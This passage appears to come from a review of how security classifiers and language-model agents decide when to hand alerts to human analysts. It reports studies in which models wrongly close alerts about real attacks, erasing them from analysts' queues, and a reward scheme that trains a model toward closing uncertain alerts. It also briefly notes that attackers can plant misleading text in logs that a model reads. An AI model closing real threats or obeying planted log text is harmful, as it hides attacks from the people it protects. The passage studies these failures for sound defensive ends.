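A p-value only ranks the new file among the old ones, and is not the chance that the answer is wrong. If the score is distance from the boundary, a bizarre app that lands 5.0 into the harmless side would get a p-value of 1 and pass.

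The original method also retrained the classifier for every file in the training set, which Barbero and colleagues estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their system, Transcendent, includes two faster versions. The inductive version sets aside one part of the labelled files for comparison and took 11.5 hours. The cross-conformal version divides the files into ten parts, uses each in turn for comparison and combines the decisions of the ten resulting evaluators by vote. It took about 36 hours.

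### What the rejected files contained

*Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats* (Jordaney, 2019) reports one test of Transcend with a classifier called Drebin. Drebin was trained on Android apps from 2010 to 2012 and tested on 9,000 apps, half of them malicious, from another collection that ran to 2014. Without rejection, Drebin caught 1,610 of the 4,500 malicious apps and called the other 2,890 harmless. Transcend rejected 2,627 of Drebin's answers. Of these, 2,386 were about malicious apps that Drebin had called harmless. The other 241 were false handovers, because they were about harmless apps that Drebin had classified correctly.

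The thresholds rejected 53% of the malicious apps and 5.4% of the harmless ones. Half the apps in the test were malicious, so 91% of the rejections were useful. If only one app in ten had been malicious, as in more realistic collections, about half of the rejections would have been false handovers. Barbero and colleagues found that merging the two very different collections had produced a much more abrupt change than occurs naturally, which made the new files easier to spot.

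Labelling the rejected files helped. When Jordaney added them to the training data, the classifier caught 94% of the malicious apps in a fresh batch, but its false alarms rose from 2 to 87 in 4,500 harmless apps.

For a fairer test, Barbero and colleagues took 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious apps from a single source. They trained on 2014 and tested on each of the next 48 months. They measured performance with F1, a standard score for finding rare things:

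F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of malicious files caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of malicious files missed. A perfect score is 1. Harmless files that the classifier correctly calls harmless don't appear in the formula, so a classifier can't earn a high F1 just by calling nearly everything harmless.

F1 averaged 0.48 over the four years without rejection, and 0.95 on the accepted files with the cross-conformal version. Thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities gave only 0.53. The rejection rate began near the 15% target and rose as the files changed. Rejections averaged 26 a day, compared with about 20 at the target rate. Barbero and colleagues regard a rising rejection rate as a useful warning that a classifier needs retraining.

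They also report an F1 of 0 on the files rejected by two of the three versions they tested, and conclude that the classifier would have got all of those files wrong, which doesn't follow. An F1 of 0 means that the classifier caught no malware among the rejected files, but it could still have classified any number of harmless files correctly. Jordaney's 2,627 rejected files also have an F1 of 0, and the classifier was right about 241 of them. The F1 of rejected files is therefore a poor measure of how much of an analyst's time goes on false handovers.

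### AURORA

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, developed a framework called AURORA to test confidence scores directly. Their revision of October 2026 covers ten Android malware classifiers and four configurations of Transcendent. Two of the classifiers have two confidence scores each, which makes sixteen scores in all. (Cavallaro also worked on Transcend and Transcendent.)

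The main dataset has 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. The classifiers trained on the 67,953 apps from 2021. Each month after that, a classifier classified the new apps, received the correct labels for up to 400 of its least confident predictions, and was updated. Data from the first six months of 2022 set the rejection thresholds, and the results cover the following 30 months.

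The team then simulated rejection with a fixed monthly quota. In the main experiment, this was also 400 files, or 11.7% of arrivals on average. At the start of each month, they set the threshold to the level that would have rejected 400 files a month over the previous six months. This requires only past scores, not labels.

AURORA uses a risk-coverage curve to judge a confidence score across all possible thresholds. It ranks a month's answers from most to least confident, accepts a growing share of them in that order (the coverage), and plots the error rate among those accepted (the risk). Suppose two answers in ten are wrong. If they are the two least confident, accepting the other eight gives no errors. If one is the most confident and the other the least, the error rate is 100% when one answer is accepted, 50% when two are, and still 12.5% when eight are. Averaged over all ten thresholds,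 the risk is 0.30, compared with 0.03 for the perfect order. The difference, 0.27, is the ranking error. The measure penalises confident mistakes heavily because they are among the accepted answers at almost any threshold.

Ranking is separate from calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A classifier that is right 92% of the time and reports 92% confidence for every file is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help choose which files to hand over. Halving every confidence value would ruin a classifier's calibration but leave the order unchanged, so the same 400 files would go to the analyst. Adjusting confidence values afterwards therefore rarely helps with a fixed quota, although Chow's rule does need accurate values.

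The table gives results for nine of the sixteen scores. DRMD is a classifier trained by reinforcement learning, DeepDrebin is a small neural network, and HCC and CADE learn to group similar files. Ranking error is multiplied by 100. Typically about 8% of answers were wrong, and at that rate a random order would score a little under 8.

| Classifier and confidence score | F1 on all files | Ranking error (lower is better) | Share of errors among the 400 least confident answers | F1 on accepted files |
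|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5% | 5.41 | 30.6% | 43.6% |
| RAMDA | 41.5% | 6.15 | 30.1% | 34.2% |
| HCC, own probability | 39.1% | 5.36 | 27.4% | 25.8% |
| HCC, comparison with similar training files | 39.1% | 7.12 | 17.2% | 43.2% |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5% | 4.53 | 30.3% | 31.1% |
| DeepDrebin, cross-conformal Transcendent | 38.4% | 4.70 | 26.7% | 45.4% |
| CADE, distance from known groups | 38.3% | 8.20 | 18.0% | 42.5% |
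| Drebin | 30.4% | 5.18 | 29.7% | 23.1% |
| Drebin, cross-conformal Transcendent | 32.2% | 5.17 | 27.2% | 38.2% |

DRMD had the highest F1, but DeepDrebin had the best ranking. Herzog and colleagues repeated the test with 50, 100 and 200 files a month, and the classifier with the highest F1 never had the most reliable ranking. An operations centre that chose its classifier by F1 would therefore not get the one whose confidence scores best showed which files to refer to an expert.

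Even the best score left more than two-thirds of the errors outside the 400 least confident answers, so an analyst who received only those answers would not see most of the mistakes. If 8% of answers are wrong and a batch containing 11.7% of the files holds 30% of the errors, about one in five answers in the batch is wrong, compared with one in twelve in a random batch. The remaining answers, roughly 80% of the batch, are correct and did not need to be handed over.

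### Why rejecting files can lower F1

Rejection lowered F1 on the accepted files for nine of the sixteen scores in the main experiment, and for ten at the smaller quotas. F1 can fall even when the share of correct answers among accepted files rises, so these drops do not show that rejection removed the better answers.

Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 40, misses 60 and raises 20 false alarms, so 8% of its answers are wrong and its F1 is 0.50. It then hands over its 117 least confident answers. These include 14 missed malicious files and 10 false alarms, but also 25 malicious files that it had caught. The error rate among the 883 accepted answers falls to 6.3%, but F1 also falls, to 0.35, because only 15 of the 40 catches remain.

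The 25 catches are now with an analyst, who will probably confirm most of them. If the analyst labels all 117 files correctly, F1 for the classifier and analyst together is 0.66, well above the original 0.50. Herzog and colleagues note that F1 on accepted files doesn't measure the outcome after an analyst's review. A fall in that score matters most if nobody reviews the rejected files, or if people treat the classifier's accepted answers as a complete list of threats.

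All four Transcendent configurations raised F1 on accepted files at every quota, by 6 to 7 percentage points at 400 files a month and by less than one point at 50. But they put a smaller share of the errors among the 400 least confident answers than Drebin and DeepDrebin did alone. The F1 gain probably comes from which files they reject. Transcendent compares an app that the classifier labels malicious with known malicious apps, many of which the classifier scores as harmless. Even an app narrowly labelled malicious fits the class better than those do, so it gets a fairly high p-value and Transcendent accepts it. An app narrowly labelled harmless fits poorly with known harmless apps, because nearly all of them score as clearly harmless, so Transcendent sends it to the analyst.

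The comparison isn't exact, because the Transcendent versions also chose different files for labelling each month. AURORA also replaced Transcendent's threshold search, which needs labels, with the monthly quota.

The two HCC rows in the table are a cleaner comparison because the classifier's answers are identical and only the confidence score differs. The score that compares files with similar training files found 17.2% of errors, against 27.4% for HCC's own probability. Yet the similarity score raised F1 on accepted files, while HCC's probability lowered it. Part of this difference in F1 arises because the similarity score rejected more arrivals (16.2% against 10.2%). The share of errors found is more relevant to a handover, and HCC's own probability is the better choice on that measure.

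### Errors with high confidence

Some classifiers were wrong more often when they were most confident. For the 1% of files that CADE's distance score rated as most familiar, 16.8% of the answers were wrong, twice the average rate. A threshold on this score did worse than random selection until it accepted about 35% of the files. DRMD had the same problem at the very top of its ranking, with an error rate of 13.0% for the most confident 1% of answers, compared with 5.5% for the most confident 10%.

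CADE's score depends on mistakes lying far from the groups of files seen in training. But malware writers often design their programs to be indistinguishable from harmless ones, as Jordaney points out. If they succeed, the program falls in the middle of the harmless group, where the classifier is most confident. The patient thief at the accounting firm relies on the same effect.

The features used to describe the files may add to the problem. Every classifier in the main experiment was given only a list of which features an app had, out of 10,000 that the team picked for their usefulness on the 2021 apps. If a malicious app from 2024 uses a new trick that none of these features records, the classifier has data only on the ordinary parts of the app. A confidence score calculated from the same features can't recover what they leave out, just as the monitor in CAGE 2 had no information about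 who had signed in.

### How confidence changes over time

All the classifiers got worse over the 30 months despite monthly updates, losing between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month. DeepDrebin lost 1.2 points a month, or about 36 points over the period.

Most of the rankings got worse too. A wrong answer from DeepDrebin had a 72% chance of getting a lower confidence score than a right one in the first six months, and a 65% chance in the last six. Guessing would give 50%. For HCC's comparison with training files, the chance fell from 62% to 48%. Transcendent's rankings declined faster than those of the classifiers it was built on.

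Results on older collections were much better. On a collection of apps from 2013 to 2018, with somewhat different training settings, DeepDrebin had an F1 of 92.8%, and rejection raised it to 96.1% on the accepted files. Its 400 least confident answers each month, again about 12% of arrivals, contained 71% of its errors, compared with 30% on the newer apps. Confidence scores therefore caught a smaller share of the errors when the classifier made more of them, which is when handovers matter most. A test on familiar or dated files can make a confidence score look far more dependable than it will be in use.

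F1 can also improve while the confidence ranking gets worse, so tracking F1 alone can miss the decline. On another collection, with 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month while the chance that a wrong answer had lower confidence than a right one fell from 76% to 46%.

Drift also makes the analysts' workload hard to plan. The quota was 400 files a month, but with a threshold set in early 2022 and left unchanged, DeepDrebin sent analysts an average of 104, partly because fewer apps arrived, while HCC's comparison score sent them 1,159. Resetting the threshold each month brought the averages to 333 and 570. The workload was even less predictable with CADE's own probabilities, which in one run sent analysts between 33 and 2,216 files a month under the same quota. Resetting the threshold to meet a quota also removes the warning that Barbero and colleagues recommend,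 because the rejection rate stays near its target even if the classifier is failing.

### From files to a live network

Any agent whose opponents try to look normal can make confident errors for the same reason. But three features of malware files make handovers to human experts easier than they would be on a network.

An app that nobody has installed yet does no harm in quarantine, and its user loses little by waiting. With the earlier figures for the cost rule, a harmless wait lowers the threshold for a handover to a 0.11 chance of error. About one answer in five is wrong in the batch of 400 files, so the batch exceeds that threshold on average. It would also exceed the threshold for a live intrusion with a holding action (0.16), but not for one where nothing is done in the meantime (0.26). Barbero and colleagues suggest a similar measure for fake accounts, in which the owner of a doubtful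 account would have to solve a simple puzzle at the next login. At the accounting firm, a doubtful sign-in could trigger a request for a second proof of identity.

A classifier also judges each file once, separately from the others. An intrusion consists of many events, so an agent that misjudges a stolen login may get another chance to detect the intrusion when the intruder starts copying files. But the agent's actions change what it sees next, so if it wrongly restores a machine, it may erase the evidence that would have revealed the mistake.

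Finally, labels for files arrive after a delay, although AURORA assumes that analysts provide them correctly and at once. Without labels, a classifier may have to learn from its own answers. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, which does this. Its performance was mediocre but steady for most of two years, then deteriorated in the last four months as its mistakes accumulated in its training data. An agent on a network gets an analyst's answer for the cases it hands over, but it may never learn that it was wrong about a case it decided alone.

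Reviewing a random sample of accepted answers would reveal such mistakes among malware files, since about one accepted answer in sixteen was wrong in the worked example. But unfamiliar attacks on a network are so rare that a small sample would almost always miss them. An operations centre would probably have to stage its own attacks to test whether an agent is still less confident when it is wrong.

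## Simulated operations centres: language models that close or escalate alerts

In a simulated company, researchers can stage as many attacks as they like and follow each one from the first log entry to the analysts' queue. Canale (2026) built such a company for *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, using Google's public descriptions of its systems. It has 200 employees with 343 computers, 23 internal services on 166 machines, and 35 kinds of log that record about 415,000 events a day. Unlike the CAGE agents, the agents in this research are language models that sort alerts.

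Canale staged 26 types of attack. In one, an account signs in from Zurich and 40 minutes later from São Paulo; in another, a service copies whole tables of user data. The simulator also produces harmless events that look like attacks, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs. It labels every event, so Canale knows the right answer for every alert. Canale tuned the detection rules when only 16 of the attack types existed, then added the other 10 to test the system on attacks that nobody had prepared it for.

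### Ten false alarms a day

Canale compares designs by the share of attacks they find within a limit of ten false alarms a day. It sorts alerts from the highest score down and counts the attacks found before false alarms exceed that limit. Simple rules that match known bad patterns found 73% of the attacks when they raised 4,640 false alarms a day, but none within the limit.

Better designs combine weak signals about the same person or machine into a risk score, r. Each signal has a weight, w, which is smaller for rules that fire often, and raises the risk to

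1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

Two signals with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 therefore raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.7, which is enough for an alert. The best design also passes 40% of each signal's weight to linked people and machines, such as from a laptop to its owner. This design found 71% of the attacks within the budget without a language model. Because signals also add risk to linked people and machines, one attack often raises several alerts.

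### Closed alerts and erased attacks

The language model receives an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and context such as the employee's role and usual hours. It labels the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. At first, Canale let it close any alert that it labelled benign with a confidence of at least 0.7.

In a two-day run, detectors without the links found 39 of 73 attacks and raised about 33 false alarms a day. Google's Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite each cut the false alarms by about 90%, to 3.3 and 2.7 a day. But Gemini 4 also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack, and flash-lite closed 31. This removed 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%) from the analysts' queue with Gemini 4, and 17 (44%) with flash-lite.

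Canale counts an attack as erased only if the detectors found it and the model then closed every alert about it. It counts erased attacks because the number of wrongly closed alerts doesn't show how many attacks went unseen. If the model closes four of an intrusion's five alerts, an analyst still opens the fifth and may uncover the rest, but nobody looks at an intrusion whose only alert was closed. Most erased attacks are probably missed handovers, but the study had no human analysts, so it can't show whether they would have judged those alerts correctly.

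### Limiting what the model can close

Canale's first remedy was to let the model close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. With flash-lite, this saved 6 of the 17 erased attacks, at the price of 4.6 more false alarms a day. The complete design goes further and works in four steps:

1. Rare, severe signals, such as a program trying to break out of the container it runs in, go straight to an analyst.
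2. The detectors combine the other signals into linked risk scores and raise alerts.
3. A fixed rule sends every alert with a risk of 0.9 or more to an analyst. The language model never sees these alerts.
4. Gemini 4 reads the remaining alerts. It can close one only by answering "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Any other answer sends the alert to an analyst.

A handover is therefore the default, and the model can cancel it only for alerts that the fixed rule has let through.

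In three simulated worlds, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of those 127, 102 reached an analyst regardless of the model's answers. Whether the other 25 reached an analyst depended on Gemini 4, and all of them did. The model closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

Canale then generated three new worlds without changing the design. In these, 23 attacks depended on the model, and it erased 4. Over all six worlds, it erased 4 of 48, or about 8%. Gemini 4 also doesn't always give the same answer to the same alert. One attack that had survived in the first three worlds disappeared when Canale ran the model on it again.

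| Design | Attacks that reach analysts | False alarms a day | Detected attacks erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors without links, no language model | 53% | 32.7 | none |
| The same, with flash-lite | 30% | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| The same, with flash-lite and limits on closing | 38% | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| The same, with Gemini 4 | 37% | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |
| Complete design with Gemini 4, first three worlds | 61% | 5.8 | 0 of 127 |
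| Complete design with Gemini 4, three fresh worlds | 57% | 5.8 | 4 of 128 |

Much of the improvement comes from the detectors. In the original two-day run, 37% of attacks reached analysts when Gemini 4 worked behind unlinked detectors and 67% when it worked behind linked ones, with 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases. The limits on closing alerts matter less, but without them Gemini 4 would have erased four attacks in the first three worlds. Applying the fixed rule before the model instead of after it changes no decisions, because the model could never close a high-risk alert, but it avoids 19% of the calls to the model. Linked detectors also create extra work, since analysts had to open about four case files for each attack found.

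Over nine scored days in the six worlds, Gemini 4 removed about 118 false alarms and erased four attacks, or one attack for every 30 false alarms. With the weights used earlier for the handover rule (100 for a missed attack and 1 for an analyst's time), the harm from the missed attacks outweighs the time saved. However, these worlds contain about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company with 200 employees would face. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and nothing else changed, the model would remove about 3,000 false alarms for each attack it erased, and letting it close alerts would be worthwhile.

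One person wrote the simulator, the attacks, the detection rules and the scoring, although the code is public. The simulated logs are also more complete than most real ones, because every system records its events and lookup tables link each device to its owner. Canale also tried the detectors on 58 days of real sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which come from a single source and have no such tables. Within the budget, they found the laboratory's test attackers only once, through a single alert. (In any such system, an attacker can also write misleading text into the logs that the model reads.)

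### Attack types held out from tuning

On the first three worlds, the complete design found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) from the 16 types that existed when Canale tuned the rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) from the ten later types. Gemini 4 changed neither number. Most of the unfamiliar attacks had raised no alert, so there was nothing to hand over.

The fresh worlds gave similar results, with 84% and 19% of attacks detected before the model read the alerts. Gemini 4 erased four attacks there, two of them of the later types, which made up only 16 of the 128 attacks detected. This suggests that the model may be worse at judging unfamiliar attacks, but there are too few cases to show it.

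Part of the gap arose because no rule compared the amount of data copied with what was normal for the account, table and hour. Several of the later attack types copy large amounts of data and leave traces in only one log. Adding this comparison found 29 of 39 of these attacks in the worlds used to develop the detectors, with no extra false alarms. But Canale added it after seeing the gap, so the result doesn't show how the system would handle the next unfamiliar attack.

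An agent that reads all the traffic doesn't depend on an earlier detector to raise an alert. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested this with requests to websites in *Escalate or Close*. A fast model reads every request and either closes it or escalates it to a slower model or a person. The researchers inserted attacks from seven families into real browsing traffic, and held out one family at a time when training and setting thresholds.

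One family was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside the website's own folder. A small language model called ModernBERT, trained on labelled attacks, escalated 99.8% of these requests when its training included the family and 55.4% when the family was held out. In both cases the threshold allowed it to escalate 5% of harmless requests. Over ten training runs, it escalated between 50% and 81% of held-out attacks. It also gave 37% to 60% of them less than a 5% chance of being an attack, making confident errors much like those of the malware classifiers.

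Two commercial models, Jev and Clef, did far better, although the team did not train them on web attacks. Each answers a yes-or-no question about a request with a probability. With the same 5% allowance, both escalated at least 97.6% of every family. With a 0.1% allowance, Jev escalated 82% to 97% of each family and Clef 68% to 91%. At that lower allowance, in the earlier example of 10,000 decisions a day with five unfamiliar attacks, Jev would make about ten false handovers a day and four or five useful ones.

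However, these attacks may have been familiar to Jev and Clef. All seven families are public, and the companies don't fully disclose what they trained the models on. Jev did escalate all nine attacks in a small set that became public only after its release, and Clef escalated four of five. But Jev also escalated 37% of harmless copies of recent attack requests, in which Kisielewicz and colleagues had replaced the attack with an ordinary value. Jev therefore reacts partly to how such requests usually look, which a careful attacker could change.

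### A reward that favours closing

A company might prefer to run a small model on its own computers so that its logs stay there. Canale trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, first by supervised learning, in which it copies correct answers, and then by reinforcement learning. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the expected reward for each answer is as follows.

| Answer | Reward if it is an attack | Reward if it is harmless | Expected reward |
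|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (close the alert) | −1 | 1 | 1 − 2p |
| Needs review | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5p |
| Malicious | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5p − 0.5 |

Closing an alert has a higher expected reward than asking for review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, where p is the probability that the alert is an attack. This holds when p is below 0.4, so a model that follows this reward will close an alert even if it has a 39% chance of being an attack. Calling the alert malicious earns more than asking for review when p is above 0.5. Handing the alert over for review is therefore the best answer only when p is between 0.4 and 0.5. This calculation leaves out the reward's smaller terms for citing the right evidence. In the earlier examples of the cost rule, a handover was already worthwhile at 0.26, or at 0.16 with a holding action.

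Canale trained the model without the ten later attack types and tested it on 83 alerts about some of them. After one round of supervised learning, the model wrongly closed 36% of these alerts. Canale then ran reinforcement learning from that starting point six times, and the share wrongly closed rose every time, to between 43% and 86%. For familiar attacks, the share also rose, from 11% to between 14% and 34%. A second round of supervised learning instead lowered the shares to 13% for the held-out types and 2% for the familiar ones, while the model closed about as many false alarms as before.

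A larger penalty for closing an attack did not consistently reduce wrongful closures of held-out types. In two of the six runs, Canale raised the penalty from 1 to 5, which should make closing worthwhile only when p is below about 0.15. Compared with runs that differed only in the penalty, wrongful closures of these types fell from 57% to 43% in one case and rose from 68% to 70% in the other.

The training method partly explains why the penalty had so little effect. It compares each answer's reward with the others in its group of eight, then divides the difference by how much the group's rewards vary. If the model asks for review in seven answers and closes an attack in one, that one scores −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 or 5. The larger penalty matters only in groups with at least three different rewards.

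Canale treats the reward as a likely but unproven explanation for the closures. In another setup, where training included all the attack types, one run of reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. Most groups also had no differences in reward for the model to learn from, so each run made few real updates.

### What stated confidence is worth

The trained models stated a confidence of 0.9 on every alert, because all the correct answers they had copied in training contained that number. Canale therefore couldn't check what probability they assigned to an attack, and a rule that lets a model close alerts at a confidence of 0.9 or more never stops these models from closing an alert. In the complete design, the model with one round of supervised learning erased 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on it. The model with two rounds erased none, but it removed fewer false alarms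 than Gemini 4 and left 10.2 false alarms a day.

The two Gemini models did vary their stated confidence, but it was only weakly informative. Canale measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to the word "benign", rather than from the text it writes, and adjusting it using alerts with known answers, but didn't test this.

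Agreement between separate judges may be a better guide to which alerts can be closed. *HydroJEV* (2026), a study of alarms in water-supply networks, found much better reason to close an alarm when two independent judges agreed it was harmless than when a single model judged it harmless. The resulting system closed alarms on that basis and sent the rest to a slower language model. It was as accurate as the slower model and cut that model's workload by about a third. This also held for a family of events that had not been used in the design.

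*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of cooperating language-model agents. Several agents investigate each alert in different ways, and the system escalates the alert if any investigation calls for it. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent using the same tools, but each alert took about 152 seconds instead of 45. The paper's definition of the false-positive rate refers to wrong decisions not to act, so it is unclear whether the rate measures false alarms or missed attacks.

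CORTEX also has an "undetermined" category for alerts without enough evidence, and groups it with the categories that need no action. If an agent can't tell what happened, a human should probably see the alert, especially when the attack is unfamiliar and the evidence is somewhere the agent wouldn't look.

### When a search finds nothing

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) showed how often missing evidence leads an agent to close an alert. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays logs from a recorded attack exercise through a working security system. An agent receives one alert, decides what to search for in the surrounding logs, and then closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst. The main test has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 relate to attacks.

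Five common ways of organising a language model's reasoning, all tested with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest method, which makes a few searches and answers in one pass, found the most attacks. Two methods had the model review its own answer. One review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

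Many errors followed searches that returned nothing. ReAct, a method that uses each result to choose the next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, and 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. An agent investigating the stolen login at the accounting firm could search for failed sign-ins, find none because the thief had the right password, and conclude that there was no attack.

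The five methods often missed different attacks. Escalating an alert whenever at least one method escalated it would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), compared with 60% for the best single method. It would also have sent analysts 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts (14%), which is probably too many for a busy operations centre.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA, which divides the work among several roles. A Strategist chooses the searches and proposes a verdict. An Adversary, which sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A Judge decides or asks for another round. AIDA can dismiss an alert only with positive evidence that it is harmless or after a sufficiently complete search. It missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% that concerned attacks, and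 only 12 of these escalations were false handovers. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

The Strategist found every attack that AIDA caught, including the extra ones. The Judge overruled it 31 times, always correctly and always to dismiss a harmless alert, so the later review by the Adversary and the Judge only reduced false handovers. The Strategist may have succeeded because it was told to treat an empty search as inconclusive, but the team had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same exercise.

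Agents that can't search may do much worse. *CT0* (2026) tested a language model on related recordings, giving it little more than each alert's type and a rough count. When analysts could review a quarter of the alert groups, the model's ranking selected 6.0% of the attack-related groups for review. Random selection would have selected about 25% of them, and ranking by number of alerts selected 42.4%.

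### What the two main benchmarks measure

AIDA's low error rate is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two ordinary kinds of web scanning. AIDA missed three of those 220 and four of the other five. In a second exercise with more varied attacks, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, but again nobody had held out any attack type. ALERT-BENCH does test the decision to hand over, since the only answers were to dismiss or escalate.

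Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) created the *SIR-Bench* benchmark at Amazon Web Services from 129 patterns in past security incidents. They replayed variations of these patterns in dedicated cloud accounts to produce realistic logs for 794 cases. Their agent has to investigate each case and classify it as a real attack or a false alarm.

| | ALERT-BENCH | SIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 225 of 1,247 alerts | 475 of 794 cases |
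| Possible answers | Dismiss or escalate | Real attack or false alarm |
| Attacks missed | 3.1% with AIDA, 40.4% to 70.2% with the five common methods | 2.9% |
| Harmless cases treated as attacks | 1.2% with AIDA | 26.6% |
| Attack types held out | None | None |

SIR-Bench also counts "novel findings", but this means evidence that wasn't in the original alert, such as which files an intruder opened, and not a new kind of attack. The agent can't say that it is unsure, so the benchmark doesn't test when it should ask for help. An operations centre could send every case that the agent calls an attack to a human, and would then receive about a quarter of the false alarms. (The results for separate kinds of attack imply nearer 31% than 26.6%.)

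Begimher and colleagues estimate that human analysts detect 85% to 90% of attacks and correctly reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. These estimates come from operational data, not from analysts working on the same cases as the agent, so they don't show that the agent is better than a human.

### Acting without waiting for a human

Canale also used the 73 attacks of the two-day run to simulate what happens when the model's verdict triggers a response. In one arrangement, a simulated human reviews every alert after a random delay that reflects working hours. In the other, a "malicious" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.8 immediately isolates the account or machine, a "benign" verdict closes the alert, and only the remaining alerts go to a human.

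When a human reviewed everything, the company contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, and analysts did 76 reviews a day. Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes and needed only 6 reviews a day, but it contained 17 attacks. It took 16 actions a day, 2 of which hit harmless activity, such as an engineer repairing a fault. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced this to 14 actions a day, 1.3 of which were mistakes.

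Whether the extra speed makes up for the 15 additional uncontained attacks depends on how fast an attack does its damage. Suppose the damage grows steadily until the attack has done all the harm it can, and treat the medians as averages. Automatic containment then does better only if an attack would do its full damage in less than

(32 × 28.7 − 17 × 8.9) / 15 ≈ 51 minutes.

This leaves out the analysts' time and the harm from wrong isolations. Fast disk-wiping malware would fall below that limit, but a thief who copies ten files a day would not.

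The automatic arrangement both isolates accounts or machines and closes alerts, but a system could do one without the other. It is fast because a "malicious" verdict triggers isolation immediately, and it probably misses attacks mainly because a "benign" verdict closes the alert. Canale did not test a system that isolates on a "malicious" verdict but still has a human review every alert. In such a system, analysts would still do 76 reviews a day, but each isolation would be provisional until they reviewed it, and they could reverse the two mistaken isolations.

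## Experiments with people: what analysts do with cases from an AI

A handover helps only if the person who receives the case decides it better than the agent would have. The worked examples of the cost rule assumed that an analyst misjudges one case in ten (h = 0.1), and Canale's reviewers were simulated. Experiments with real people can measure how often analysts misjudge cases, and whether seeing an AI's opinion makes them do so more often.

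### Microsoft's phishing trial

The most informative experiment concerns phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into revealing a password or opening something harmful. Microsoft sells a language-model agent that sorts the emails employees report as suspicious. For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company and asked each to label 25 reported emails as malicious or not.

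A control group of 52 analysts received the emails in random order and heard nothing about an AI. An "Aware" group of 56 first received the emails that the agent had classified as malicious, and saw its verdict and a short explanation for every email. They also learned that its "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95%. A "Blind" group of 59 received the emails in the same order as the Aware group but didn't know that an agent had sorted them. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, with four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one.

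The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors by replacing the verdict and explanation on some of them. Each queue contained one malicious email labelled harmless, one harmless email labelled malicious, and 23 emails with the agent's correct verdicts.

Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure is partly calculated, on the assumption that the agent makes no errors and, like the product, closes every email it calls harmless, so that analysts open only malicious ones. When 12% of reported emails are malicious, this filter alone gives analysts about 8.5 times as many attacks per email opened, though they spend longer on each. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the filter and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.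 If 20% of emails are malicious and the agent makes errors at the rate planted in the experiment, the figure falls to 3.1 times.

The planted errors say more about handovers. The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email when they reviewed the whole queue.

| Email | Wrong with the agent's verdict | Wrong in the control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | 12% | 18% | Not significant |
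| Malicious, agent called it harmless | 46% | 17% | 29 points (p = 0.001) |
| Harmless, agent right | 14% | 35% | 21 points (p = 0.009) |
| Harmless, agent called it malicious | 54% | 48% | Not significant |

About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed the attack, compared with 9 of 52 in the control group. Bono concludes that analysts do not accept "malicious" verdicts without checking them, because the two groups did about equally badly on the planted false alarm. But each analyst saw only one false alarm, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from roughly −13 to +24 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out that wrong "malicious" verdicts also have a sizeable effect.

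Unaided analysts also did worse than assumed in the earlier examples. The control group caught 79% of malicious emails and cleared 65% of the harmless emails that had correct verdicts. Both figures are below the ranges Begimher and colleagues give for human analysts.

### Hide the email or hide the verdict?

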